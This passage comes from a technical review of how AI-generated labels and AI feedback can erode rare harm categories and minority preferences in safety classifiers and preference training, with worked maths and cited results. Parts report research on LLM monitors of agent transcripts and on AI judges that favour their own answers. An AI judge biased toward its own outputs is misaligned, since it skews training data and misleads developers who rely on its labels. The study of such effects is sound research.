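As a counter-example, Hakimi and colleagues trained four small language models to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Hostile comments are the minority class, at about 22% of the test set. The table gives the F1 score on that class, averaged over ten runs.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
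| 3,800 from humans | 0.603 | 0.573 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.610 | 0.596 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.621 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.583 | 0.599 | 0.596 | 0.563 |
| About 24,700 from Qwen3.5 | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.602 |

With equal numbers of labels, all four models did at least as well when trained on GPT-5.2's labels as on human labels, but three did worse when trained on Qwen3.5's. With the larger set of AI labels, three models did better with GPT-5.2's labels than with human labels, and all four did better with Qwen3.5's, though one by only 0.001. More labels didn't always help, since german-bert did clearly worse with the full set of GPT-5.2 labels than with the smaller one.

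The minority class, hostile comments, did not shrink in these classifiers' predictions. The test set has roughly 220 hostile comments. Depending on the model, classifiers trained on human labels missed 65–77 of them, those trained on the large GPT-5.2 set missed 55–79, and those trained on the large Qwen3.5 set missed 49–61. The Qwen3.5-trained classifiers had higher recall but also raised more false alarms, about 3.2 for every miss, compared with 2.1 or 2.2 for those trained on human or GPT-5.2 labels.

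More worryingly, the classifiers trained on AI labels tended to be more confident in their errors. With human labels, 2–14% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's. Human reviewers who check only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the mistakes. If such a classifier labeled the next batch, a confidence threshold would also let more of its errors through.

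### Why the two studies disagree

The number of labels is part of the explanation. Lu and Smith compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, while Hakimi and colleagues' largest AI-labelled set was 6.5 times the size of the human one. The extra volume was necessary for Qwen3.5's labels but not for GPT-5.2's, which already matched the human labels at equal volume. Performance levelled off early in Lu and Smith's experiments, so more labels from the 7B model probably wouldn't have closed the gap on Toxic.

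The labelling models in the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 and a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, were also far stronger than a 7B model from 2024. A better labeller has less bias for the student to inherit, and Lu and Smith expect their warning to matter less as models improve. The TikTok labellers also answered two narrow questions instead of one broad one. With 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2, this change alone raised macro-F1 by 2–5 points.

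The tasks also differed. The TikTok classifiers made a yes-or-no decision about a class that was uncommon but not rare. On Toxic, the classifier had to separate hate speech from offensive language, and AI annotators often confuse different types of harm.

The human labels also differed in quality. Each of the 3,800 TikTok training labels came from one crowdworker, while each test label was a majority vote among at least three people, who often disagreed. GPT-5.2 could therefore agree with the majority more often than a single annotator did.

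Label quality is probably the most important of these differences, but neither study varied it separately from the task. Both results also provide little evidence about a harm that appears in one message in a thousand.

### What a majority vote does to a rare category

Developers often try to improve AI labels by having several models vote. Suppose three models make independent errors and each recognises a share $r$ of the self-harm messages. At least two of them recognise a given message with probability

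$$R = r^3 + 3r^2(1-r)$$

If each model has 60% recall, the majority reaches 65%, but if each has 40%, the majority reaches only 35%. Voting helps when the typical voter is right more often than not and hurts otherwise. Adding voters strengthens both effects, so five voters with 40% recall would reach only 32%.

The rule for combining the votes matters more than the number of voters. In this table, each of three voters also wrongly flags 1% of other messages.

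| Rule for applying the self-harm label | Recall if each voter has 60% | Recall if each voter has 40% | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter decides | 60% | 40% | 1% |
| At least two agree | 65% | 35% | 0.03% |
| All three agree | 22% | 6% | 0.0001% |
| Any one is enough | 94% | 78% | 3% |

A majority vote can improve precision while missing more of the rare examples. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages involve self-harm. A single voter with 40% recall finds 400 of them and raises 990 false alarms, so its precision is 29%. A majority of three independent voters like this finds only 352 but raises about 30 false alarms, which lifts precision to 92%. A developer who spot-checked only the messages labeled as self-harm would see the high precision but not the 648 missed messages. Flagging every message that received at least one vote would find 784 cases, but people would have to sort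 through about 3,700 flagged messages.

Real models don't make independent errors. If all three miss exactly the same messages, recall stays at 40% under any rule for combining their votes.

### How Qwen3Guard's developers relabelled their data

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a pipeline that begins with a vote and then has newly trained models revise the labels:

1. Several Qwen models label the data, and the team combines their votes using a small set of human-labelled examples as a reference. The resulting safety labels have an F1 above 0.9 on human-labelled validation data. For the kind of harm, the team takes the most common answer.
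2. The team splits the data into halves and trains two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labels the half it didn't train on. Where the pair disagrees, the example becomes "controversial".
3. The team splits the data again, and models trained on one half improve the labels of the other half by distillation, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

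Swapping halves is a sensible precaution because a model tends to repeat wrong labels it was trained on and may correct them on examples it has never seen. This works for random errors, but if the original voters consistently mistook encouragement of self-harm for harassment, both halves would contain that mistake, and the models trained on each half would learn it before relabelling the other.

The second step relies on the fact that doubling the safe examples makes a classifier more permissive. But the report calls the model trained on extra safe examples "Strict", so the names are probably swapped. This wouldn't change which examples are labelled controversial, because the label depends only on whether the models disagree, but anyone copying the recipe should measure which model is stricter.

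Distillation raised the average F1 by 0.5–1.1 points, depending on whether the task was to judge prompts or answers and on how the team counted controversial cases. The team credits the removal of noisy labels. The gain is small, and an average can't show whether some of the labels removed as noise were correct but belonged to unusual examples. In the team's tests, the finished classifier did well on most kinds of harm but poorly on copyright violations, which the report describes as relatively rare. Either drift or a lack of training examples could cause that weakness.

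Safety classifiers commonly perform better on some categories than on others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, two categories taken from Instagram's rules. The paper suggests that some risks are underrepresented in development, though these scores can't show whether AI labelling caused the difference.

### Throwing out disputed labels

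A model can also check a dataset's existing labels. *Shieldstral* (2026) removed examples from public safety datasets when an open-source language model's label differed from the original. This removes many mistakes, but it also favours examples that the checking model can already classify. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 harassment messages and 1,000 self-harm messages, all correctly labelled, and the checker correctly labels 90% of the harassment and 60% of the self-harm. The filter keeps 8,100 harassment messages and 600 self-harm messages, so the ratio rises from 9:1 to 13.5:1 even though every remaining label is correct.

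Changing the disputed labels carries a similar risk. In *Protect* (2025), a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from failing a safety check to passing it. The developers regard these changes as corrected false positives, and many probably were. But a teacher that missed subtle harm would produce the same statistics, so someone would have to check a sample of the changed labels by hand.

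### Using disagreement in stages

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, kept the disputed examples and used them for later stages of training. Their classifier looks for unsafe content in a question, often with an image, and in another model's reasoning and answer. Three models judged each example as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, and the amount of agreement decided what happened next:

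- The classifier first trained on 4,625 examples with unanimous votes.
- It then trained on 4,950 examples with two votes against one. This stage used direct preference optimisation, which makes the majority's judgement more probable and the minority's less probable.
- In the last stage, human experts resolved 287 examples on which all three models disagreed. The researchers added 726 examples that the classifier still got wrong, according to a stronger model.

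Training only on unanimous votes would have underrepresented borderline content. "Potentially harmful" examples make up 11% of the unanimous set and 32% of the two-to-one set, although the 32% is affected by the researchers' decision to choose two-to-one examples so that half were safe.

On 2,000 expert-checked test examples, F1 rose from 47.7% before training to 90.7% after the first stage, 92.1% after the second and 93.1% after the third. Most of the gain came from the first stage, which used the easy examples. "Potentially harmful" and "harmful" are one class in this score, so a shift between them would not change it.

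Treating the minority vote as wrong is risky for rare harms. If three independent voters each recognise a certain harm 40% of the time, exactly one will catch it in 43% of cases, and training will then push the classifier away from the correct answer. In another 22%, no voter catches the harm, and the example enters the first stage as unanimously safe. On a random sample of 150 test examples, the majority vote had a recall of 92%, so the voters were usually much better than in this example. Xiang and colleagues don't report whether they were equally good on each kind of harm.

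The researchers call the training iterative, but the classifier's own errors have little chance to compound because the labels come from outside models and experts. When the classifier disagrees with a label in the last stage, an outside model decides which is right.

### Starting from 2,000 labels

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, let a classifier label most of its own training data. They took about 77,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, kept the labels of 200 or 2,000, and used the rest as unlabelled text. They trained a small model with FixMatch and two of its successors. Of these, MultiMatch did best on WildGuard's own test. It trains three output layers and gives a pseudo-label more weight when the layers agree and their predictions have been stable over time.

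These methods need altered copies of each text that keep the same label. Translating a prompt into another language and back sometimes changed its meaning, so the researchers also had language models replace the harmful phrases with alternatives that preserved the intent. The table shows F1 on harmful prompts. Where training included unlabelled text, it used MultiMatch and these rewritten prompts.

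| Training data | WildGuard test | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| 200 labels and unlabelled text | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.672 |
| 2,000 labels | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| 2,000 labels and unlabelled text | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |
| All 77,000 labels | 0.870 | – | – |

On the WildGuard test, a classifier trained on 2,000 labels and a pool of unlabelled prompts scored within 1.4 points of one trained on the full set of labels. But on OpenAI's moderation set, the unlabelled prompts lowered the score by 7.4 points. All three methods scored lower on that set with 2,000 labels, whichever way the researchers altered the text.

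Dinută and colleagues blame the small model and the lack of variety in the unlabelled prompts, which all came from WildGuardMix. A difference in policy may also have contributed. Qwen3Guard's developers found that the OpenAI set's labels are more permissive about borderline content and that WildGuard's classifier flags too much of it. Pseudo-labels might have pulled the new classifier towards WildGuard's stricter standard. This can't be confirmed from F1 alone, because F1 would also fall if the classifier missed more harmful content.

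The experiment is a weak test of drift because the labelled set had only two labels and equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. WildGuardMix covers 13 kinds of harm, and a classifier could stop detecting one of the less common kinds while its overall F1 went up.

Confident pseudo-labels can also inflate a harmful class. *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move* (2022) accepted labels only at extreme probabilities, such as above 0.995 for hateful memes. It reviewed 822 memes that its model had labelled hateful and considered only 282 of the labels potentially valid. In the image experiments with CReST, by contrast, rare labels were nearly always right. Discarding pseudo-labels until both classes are the same size, as *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks* (2023) does, wouldn't remove the wrong hateful labels.

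### Evidence from several rounds

No published study appears to have tracked recall for each kind of harm over several rounds of a safety pipeline. Existing multi-round experiments report either overall performance or the share of each class. *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* (2017) already called "semantic drift" the most challenging problem in repeated automatic labelling, and tried to limit it by combining two very different learners, a slur collector and a neural network.

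A small class's share of the labels can grow if the developer intervenes. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026), which isn't about safety, describes repeatedly pseudo-labelling politicians' tweets into three classes. After one round, the model's average confidence was 0.94 on the first class and 0.87 on the third, so a confidence threshold would have favoured the first. The researchers gave rare classes more weight in training and limited how many pseudo-labels each class could add. The smallest class rose from 10% of the selected labels in an early round to 17% in a later one, though this doesn't show that those labels were correct.

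*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) provides the best evidence that a safety classifier can improve by training on its own labels. The paper studies monitors, which are models that read transcripts and flag harmful requests or dangerous actions by AI agents. In each round, the model labelled the data after reasoning at length, then trained to give the same answer immediately, in one token. It improved in every round, and after five rounds without any true labels, it came close to a model trained on true labels.

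This differs from the loop in which each round adds new errors at a constant rate. The labels came from the model's slower and more accurate mode, and training the fast mode also improved the slow one, so the labels could get better from round to round. But the task had only two answers. Martin and Roger's usual metric, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This metric can rise even if the model labels too few transcripts harmful.

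Their other experiments show that a monitor can mistake other harms for the category it was trained on, even without repeated self-labelling. After training on cyberattacks, the monitor also flagged chemical harms and misinformation when the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected this. In a system that allows one label per message, a classifier with the same tendency could label rare harms as a familiar category.

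Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, built a safety pipeline with several rounds and ten categories, including self-harm and animal cruelty. In each round, the latest classifier and three other models vote on whether an image belongs to its labelled category. The researchers keep the images with enough weighted votes and train the next classifier on them. In round $t$, the weights are

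$$\text{SafeVision: } w\sqrt{t} \qquad\qquad \text{each other model: } \frac{1-w\sqrt{t}}{3}$$

The classifier's own vote therefore counts for more each round, on the assumption that it has become more accurate. If $w = 0.25$ and an image needs a total above 0.5 to be kept, all four votes are equal in the first round, and the other three models can keep an image that SafeVision rejects. By the fourth round, SafeVision's vote is worth 0.5 and the others' votes add up to 0.5, so SafeVision alone can remove any image. If it fails to recognize one kind of self-harm image, it can remove the examples that might have corrected the error.

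The results show no sign of a general collapse. Performance rose quickly in the first two rounds and had stabilised by the fourth, when the filter was removing less than 1% of the images. On a separate set of hand-labelled images, the finished classifier reached 91.3% accuracy, against 75.8% for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues also report results for each category, but only for the finished classifier. Their larger test set comes from a collection that four models filtered by unanimous vote, so it can't contain harmful images that the vote missed.

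## AI feedback and minority preferences

When an AI labels preferences instead of harms, the minority at risk is the people who prefer the less popular answer. Labelling errors can erase their preference from the data, just as they can erase a rare harm. Their preference can also fade when every label is right, because training on the labels tends to turn a small majority into a large one.

### How a judge's choice becomes a label

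The method goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Bai and colleagues collected prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and put each one through these steps:

1. The assistant wrote two answers.
2. A second model, the judge, read the conversation, both answers and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One of these asked which answer was less harmful and more like something a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.
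3. The judge's probabilities for "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to 1, became the label.

The next steps were preference-model training and reinforcement learning, as in any AI feedback loop. The preference model was trained on 182,831 of these AI-labelled comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons about helpfulness.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular alternative that skips the preference model. It trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$ with a winning answer $y^+$ and a losing answer $y^-$, it minimises

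$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training (the *reference*), and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The loss falls when the model makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable than the reference did. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference.

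Developers still use AI feedback, with some changes. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes AI judges that reason in writing before they choose, and rubrics, which list the criteria for judging an answer. According to a chapter summary from Manning, the book's publisher, developers often send hard or sensitive cases to people and leave the bulk to AI. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses the company's written principles to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions of Claude. One model's preferences can therefore help shape its successor's.

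### Where a minority view can disappear

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and 40 prefer a gentle one. If the dataset contains all 100 votes, the preference model fits them best by giving the blunt answer a 60% chance of winning. If it contains only the winner, the data look the same as if everyone had preferred the blunt answer. Hard labels from an AI judge also lose this information about disagreement, because they record only the winner.

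Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. But they checked calibration on test questions with an accepted better answer, and such questions can't show whether the probabilities match how people split when they disagree.

When Bai and colleagues had the judge think step by step, its reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped every probability to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than clamping to between 20% and 80%. Clamping makes the labels less confident, but a near tie that became a confident choice during the reasoning still gets the same 60/40 label as an obvious case. Running the judge several times and counting its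 choices would separate the two, but it would take several times as much compute.

A minority preference can also disappear because a preference model gives each answer only one score. If 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones, the short answer gets the higher score for everyone. Drawing principles at random adds some variety, but Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles ad hoc and many were similar, so they are no substitute for a sample of people with different views.

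Rare harms pose a simpler problem because the assistant gets no feedback on situations its prompts never raise. If a harm appeared in 0.1% of the 182,831 prompts, about 183 comparisons would involve it. If only one of the 16 principles mentioned that harm, the judge would have received that principle in about 11 of those comparisons.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that a minority preference can nearly vanish even if the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly. Standard training maximises the average reward $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

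$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. If 51% of people prefer coffee to tea, a model trained this way always recommends coffee.

With the penalty, the best possible policy (the model's probabilities for each answer) is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

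For two answers, this takes a simple form in terms of odds. Reward models usually assume that the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. A 60/40 preference has odds of 1.5, so

$$\text{new odds} = \text{reference odds} \times 1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

If the reference gives both answers equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the new odds are 1.5 and the model reproduces the 60/40 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common value for DPO, the odds are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ and the split becomes about 98/2. Labels clamped to 60/40 therefore don't guarantee a moderate assistant.

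The reference matters just as much. The table shows how often the trained model gives the answer that 60% of people prefer.

| Probability under the reference | After training, $\beta = 1$ | After training, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

Only one of the six results is right. In the top row with $\beta = 1$, the model gives the more popular answer 14% of the time because the reference model rarely gave it. Preference collapse can therefore favour whatever the model already tended to say, rather than the answer most people prefer. Adjusting $\beta$ can't fix this in general, because the value that gives the right split depends on the question.

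Reference models often give one answer far more probability than another. Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write two random answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One answer usually had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability shrinks with every word. If each extra word halves it, an answer ten words longer is about a thousand times less probable.

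This explanation also makes the measurement less alarming. The researchers compared exact texts, but a model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways. Each gentle answer may be very improbable even though the model gives gentle answers 40% of the time. To measure the loss of a minority view, researchers would need to sort many answers by the view they express.

### Using each model as the next reference

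Suppose a developer now repeats the training, and each round's model becomes the reference for the next. People still prefer the first answer 60/40, the labels record this correctly, and $\beta$ is 1. After the first round, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time. In the second round the reference odds are 1.5, so the new odds are $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, or 69%. The share rises to 77% after the third round and 98% after the tenth.

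After $t$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. A penalty that looks strong in each round becomes weak over the whole series, because each round only limits the distance from the previous model.

No label is wrong at any point. Adding more human labels wouldn't help here, though it does limit the damage when a labeller's errors feed back into its training data. People would keep splitting 60/40, and training would keep multiplying the odds. Using the original model as the reference in every round would keep the split at 60/40. In practice, the split would probably shift more slowly than in this example, because developers usually stop training before it reaches the theoretical optimum.

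### A regulariser that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to replace the penalty. The new objective rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\,]$$

The term $-\log\pi$ is large when an answer is improbable, so the model gains something by keeping rare answers available. To see why this gives the right split, let $\pi^*$ be the policy that matches the preferences exactly, with $\pi^*(y\mid x) = e^{r(x,y)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then $r = \log\pi^* + \log Z$, and the objective becomes

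$$\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

This is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. A 60/40 preference produces a model that splits 60/40, whatever the reference model was, so in principle repeated rounds do no harm. Xiao and colleagues proved that this is essentially the only regulariser with this property, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

The pure version failed on real text because nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense, and the regulariser rewards the model for keeping them available too. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B, for which lower values generally mean more natural text, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. The researchers therefore applied the regulariser only to answers whose probability under the reference model was above a threshold $\alpha$, and kept a penalty for diverging from the reference model on all others.

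The table shows the mismatch between the trained model's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of answers, measured by KL divergence, for Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$.

| Training | Mismatch | Perplexity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Matching, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 |
| Matching, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 |
| Matching, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 |

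At its best, the method cut the mismatch by about 29%. For OPT-1.3B, the mismatch fell 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68. However, much of the mismatch remained, and Llama's answers more than doubled in length.

The method also protects minorities less than its name suggests. Its threshold excludes the answers to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability, and these may include the rare views most in need of protection. The method matches the preferences encoded in the reward model, so if an AI judge has already reduced a 40% minority to 10%, the method reproduces the 10%. Xiao and colleagues also divide the reward by $\beta$ before matching it, arguing that this may better approximate people's true preferences. At $\beta = 0.1$, this turns a measured 60/40 preference into a 98/2 target.

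### Do models amplify their own traits?

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated training directly. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. The researchers trained language models on a small set of examples to give them one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". Each model then produced the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored, from 1 to 100, how strongly the answers showed the trait. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's in the fourth round or later.

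When the models learned from documents that their predecessors had written, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. In most runs it stayed level or faded. Where amplification did occur, small changes in the setup could prevent it. In a similar test with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples of it but faded almost to zero with 26. With hundreds of new examples per round, traits tended to persist without growing, in some runs for 20 rounds.

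In each round of continual DPO, the researchers paired an answer from the newest model with one from the initial model and always marked the newest model's answer as the winner. Training continued from the latest model, which also served as the reference. Traits now grew reliably, and in some runs they became extreme. When every round restarted from the initial model instead, the growth mostly disappeared. It remained only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then it stopped after the second round.

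Both results fit the odds calculation. With a moving reference, the effect of a fixed preference multiplies from round to round, while a restart removes the accumulated change. But restarting also discards the useful changes from earlier rounds unless the new data can reproduce them.

The experiment shows what happens if something consistently favours the newest model's answers, but not whether users or AI judges would do so. Very strong traits were also often easy to notice. One superstitious model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis. DPO damaged coherence less, although sentences became very short.

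Traits also differ from categories. A category is a group of examples that makes up a share of the data, and it can shrink because another group takes its place. A trait score measures how strongly a quality shows in the answers on average, so a score of 30 could mean that every answer is slightly superstitious or that a third of them are extremely so. Traits can also grow without any loss of variety. As superstition increased under continual DPO, the models' word choices at first became less predictable.

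The low rate of amplification is reassuring about the risk that a harmful quirk will grow, but it is weak evidence about whether a rare view or harm would survive. The seeded trait faded in many runs, which would have been the problem if that trait had been the only source of a minority's preferred answers.

### The cost of thin coverage

Preference training can also work less well for rare harms because there are few examples of them. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO to teach three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters to prefer safe answers. They started from publicly available versions that lacked the models' built-in safety training. After training, they used GPT-4o-mini to sort the prompts by kind of harm and compared harms that each made up less than 5% of the training data with more common ones.

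With standard DPO, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts about the rare harms, compared with 16.5% for the others. Prompts about the rare harms made up 14% of the training set but 39% of the test set, so average performance on data like the training set would have hidden much of the problem.

The comparison is evidence about thin coverage rather than drift, because nobody relabelled the data between rounds or trained a later model on an earlier one's choices. It also can't fully isolate the effect of rarity, since some of these harms may be harder to recognise. Still, it suggests that if drift from labelling errors pushed a well-covered harm below 5% of the data, the assistant might handle it worse.

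As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues trained the model on easy examples before hard ones. They called an example easy if the untrained model's answer resembled the safe answer more than the unsafe one. They divided the examples into three stages of increasing difficulty, added harder ones gradually within each stage, and used the model from each stage as the reference for the next.

| Harms in the training data | Harmful responses, standard DPO | Harmful responses, staged training |
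|---|---|---|
| Under 5% each | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| 5% or more each | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The method cut failure rates by about three quarters for both rare and common harms, though the drop in percentage points was larger for rare ones. The models were still about 1.7 times as likely to fail on rare harms as on common ones, only slightly better than the 1.8 times under standard DPO.

The moving reference did no obvious harm here, and there is a good reason for that. When one answer is safe and the other explains how to write malware, the developer wants the model to choose the safe one nearly every time, so turning 60/40 into 98/2 is an improvement. It becomes a loss when both answers are acceptable and people reasonably disagree. (The moving reference probably wasn't the main source of the gains. A version with a fixed reference and gradually harder examples cut harmful responses by 9.7 points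 on average, while a version with a moving reference and random order within each stage cut them by about 4.)

Filtering the data may also have changed the mix of harms, as can happen whenever an AI discards labels it disagrees with. Kumar and colleagues began with 92,840 pairs from two public datasets and had GPT-4o-mini check that the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe. Only about 11,000 pairs passed. They had good reason to filter, since GPT-4o-mini judged 82% of the preferred answers in one dataset unsafe.

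### When the model is its own judge

Some developers let the assistant judge its own answers, train it on the results, and repeat. This should be the worst case for drift, yet such models often improve. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study a simple version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it:

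$$r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

Each round therefore makes probable answers more probable. The researchers prove an upper limit on how often the final model remains undecided, meaning that it gives its own most probable answer, $y_T^*$, a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad A=c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

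Here $n$ is the number of answer pairs in each round and $T$ is the number of rounds. The quantity $\kappa_0$ measures how undecided the first model was. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the top answer, so it equals 2 if that probability is always one half and 1,000 if it is always one in a thousand. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability any top answer receives during the process, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between a top answer and its runner-up. The term $B_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while $A$ stays the same, so even a very undecided model can become decisive. Larger batches help because the remaining limit falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

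Training a model towards its most common answer is useful when that answer is usually correct. If a model solves an equation correctly 60% of the time and makes scattered mistakes otherwise, this training raises its accuracy to nearly 100%. Fu and colleagues cite experiments on reasoning problems in which this simple reward beat trained reward models. Self-training can similarly improve a safety monitor if its considered judgements are better than its quick ones.

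Fu and colleagues overstate the result when they also describe it as a safeguard against a flawed first model amplifying its own biases. The effect of the first model's uncertainty fades, but the effect of its preferences doesn't. With $\beta = 1$ and enough data, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, which never changes which answer is ahead. If the first model gave a 60% probability that a veiled threat was a joke, that probability would rise to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three rounds. The researchers themselves note that the early rounds aim for internal consistency rather than a fit to an outside preference.

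In practice, systems often have the model grade answers instead of ranking them by its raw probabilities. The model can give a high grade to an answer it rarely writes, so the resulting ranking can differ from the one based on probabilities, and may be better or worse. It therefore matters which features of its own answers a model grades highly.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. A model that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better, so the researchers used only pairs of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. The researchers took the share of pairs in which a judge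 chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons between other models' answers.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Stronger models weren't reliably fairer. A bias score near zero doesn't guarantee quality. Llama 3.2 3B showed no bias because it almost never made the same choice after the answers were swapped.

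The baseline corrects for how consistently a judge chooses, but not for its style preferences. A judge that rates bullet points highly and also writes them will appear to favor its own writing. Whether the cause is self-preference or style hardly matters for drift, because the next model learns to write more like the judge either way.

Self-preference matters most when the pairs mix answers from different models. Suppose people are split 60/40 between two styles, and a judge that writes in the more popular style shifts the labels to 70/30 by favouring its own. If each round's model becomes the reference for the next and $\beta = 1$, the popular style reaches 93% after three rounds, compared with 77% under accurate labels. If the judge writes in the less popular style, the bias favours the minority. In Constitutional AI, both answers come from the same assistant, so a general preference for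 that assistant's work gives no reason to choose one over the other. A preference for the assistant's most typical phrasing still could, and would have much the same effect as Fu and colleagues' reward.

Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by changing the prompt so that the judge picked a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on at least three of the five won overall. This method needs no retraining, but the final label is still a majority vote, so 3–2 and 5–0 decisions look the same unless the developer keeps the individual votes.

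## When AI also writes the examples

If AI mislabels a rare message, a person could still find it in the dataset and relabel it, but a model that writes the training examples can leave such messages out entirely. Developers often mix collected messages with generated ones, as Qwen3Guard's developers did, because real examples of rare harms are scarce. If a model trains on generated examples and then writes the next batch, rare cases can disappear even when every label is correct.

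This is one form of *model collapse*, the decay of models that train on the output of earlier models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found at least four meanings of the term in the literature, including errors that grow without limit and output that shrinks to a few kinds of example. Experiments on model collapse use small image generators and small language models, and none of those described here generated training data for a safety classifier over several rounds.

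### How chance removes a rare category

Suppose 1% of real messages concern self-harm, and a generator reproduces that share perfectly. If it writes 100 messages, the chance that none of them concerns self-harm is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

A model that learns only from those 100 messages gives self-harm a probability of zero, so it writes no examples for its successor either. The category can return only if somebody adds data from outside. (A real language model would remember something about self-harm from its earlier training, so its loss would be less absolute.)

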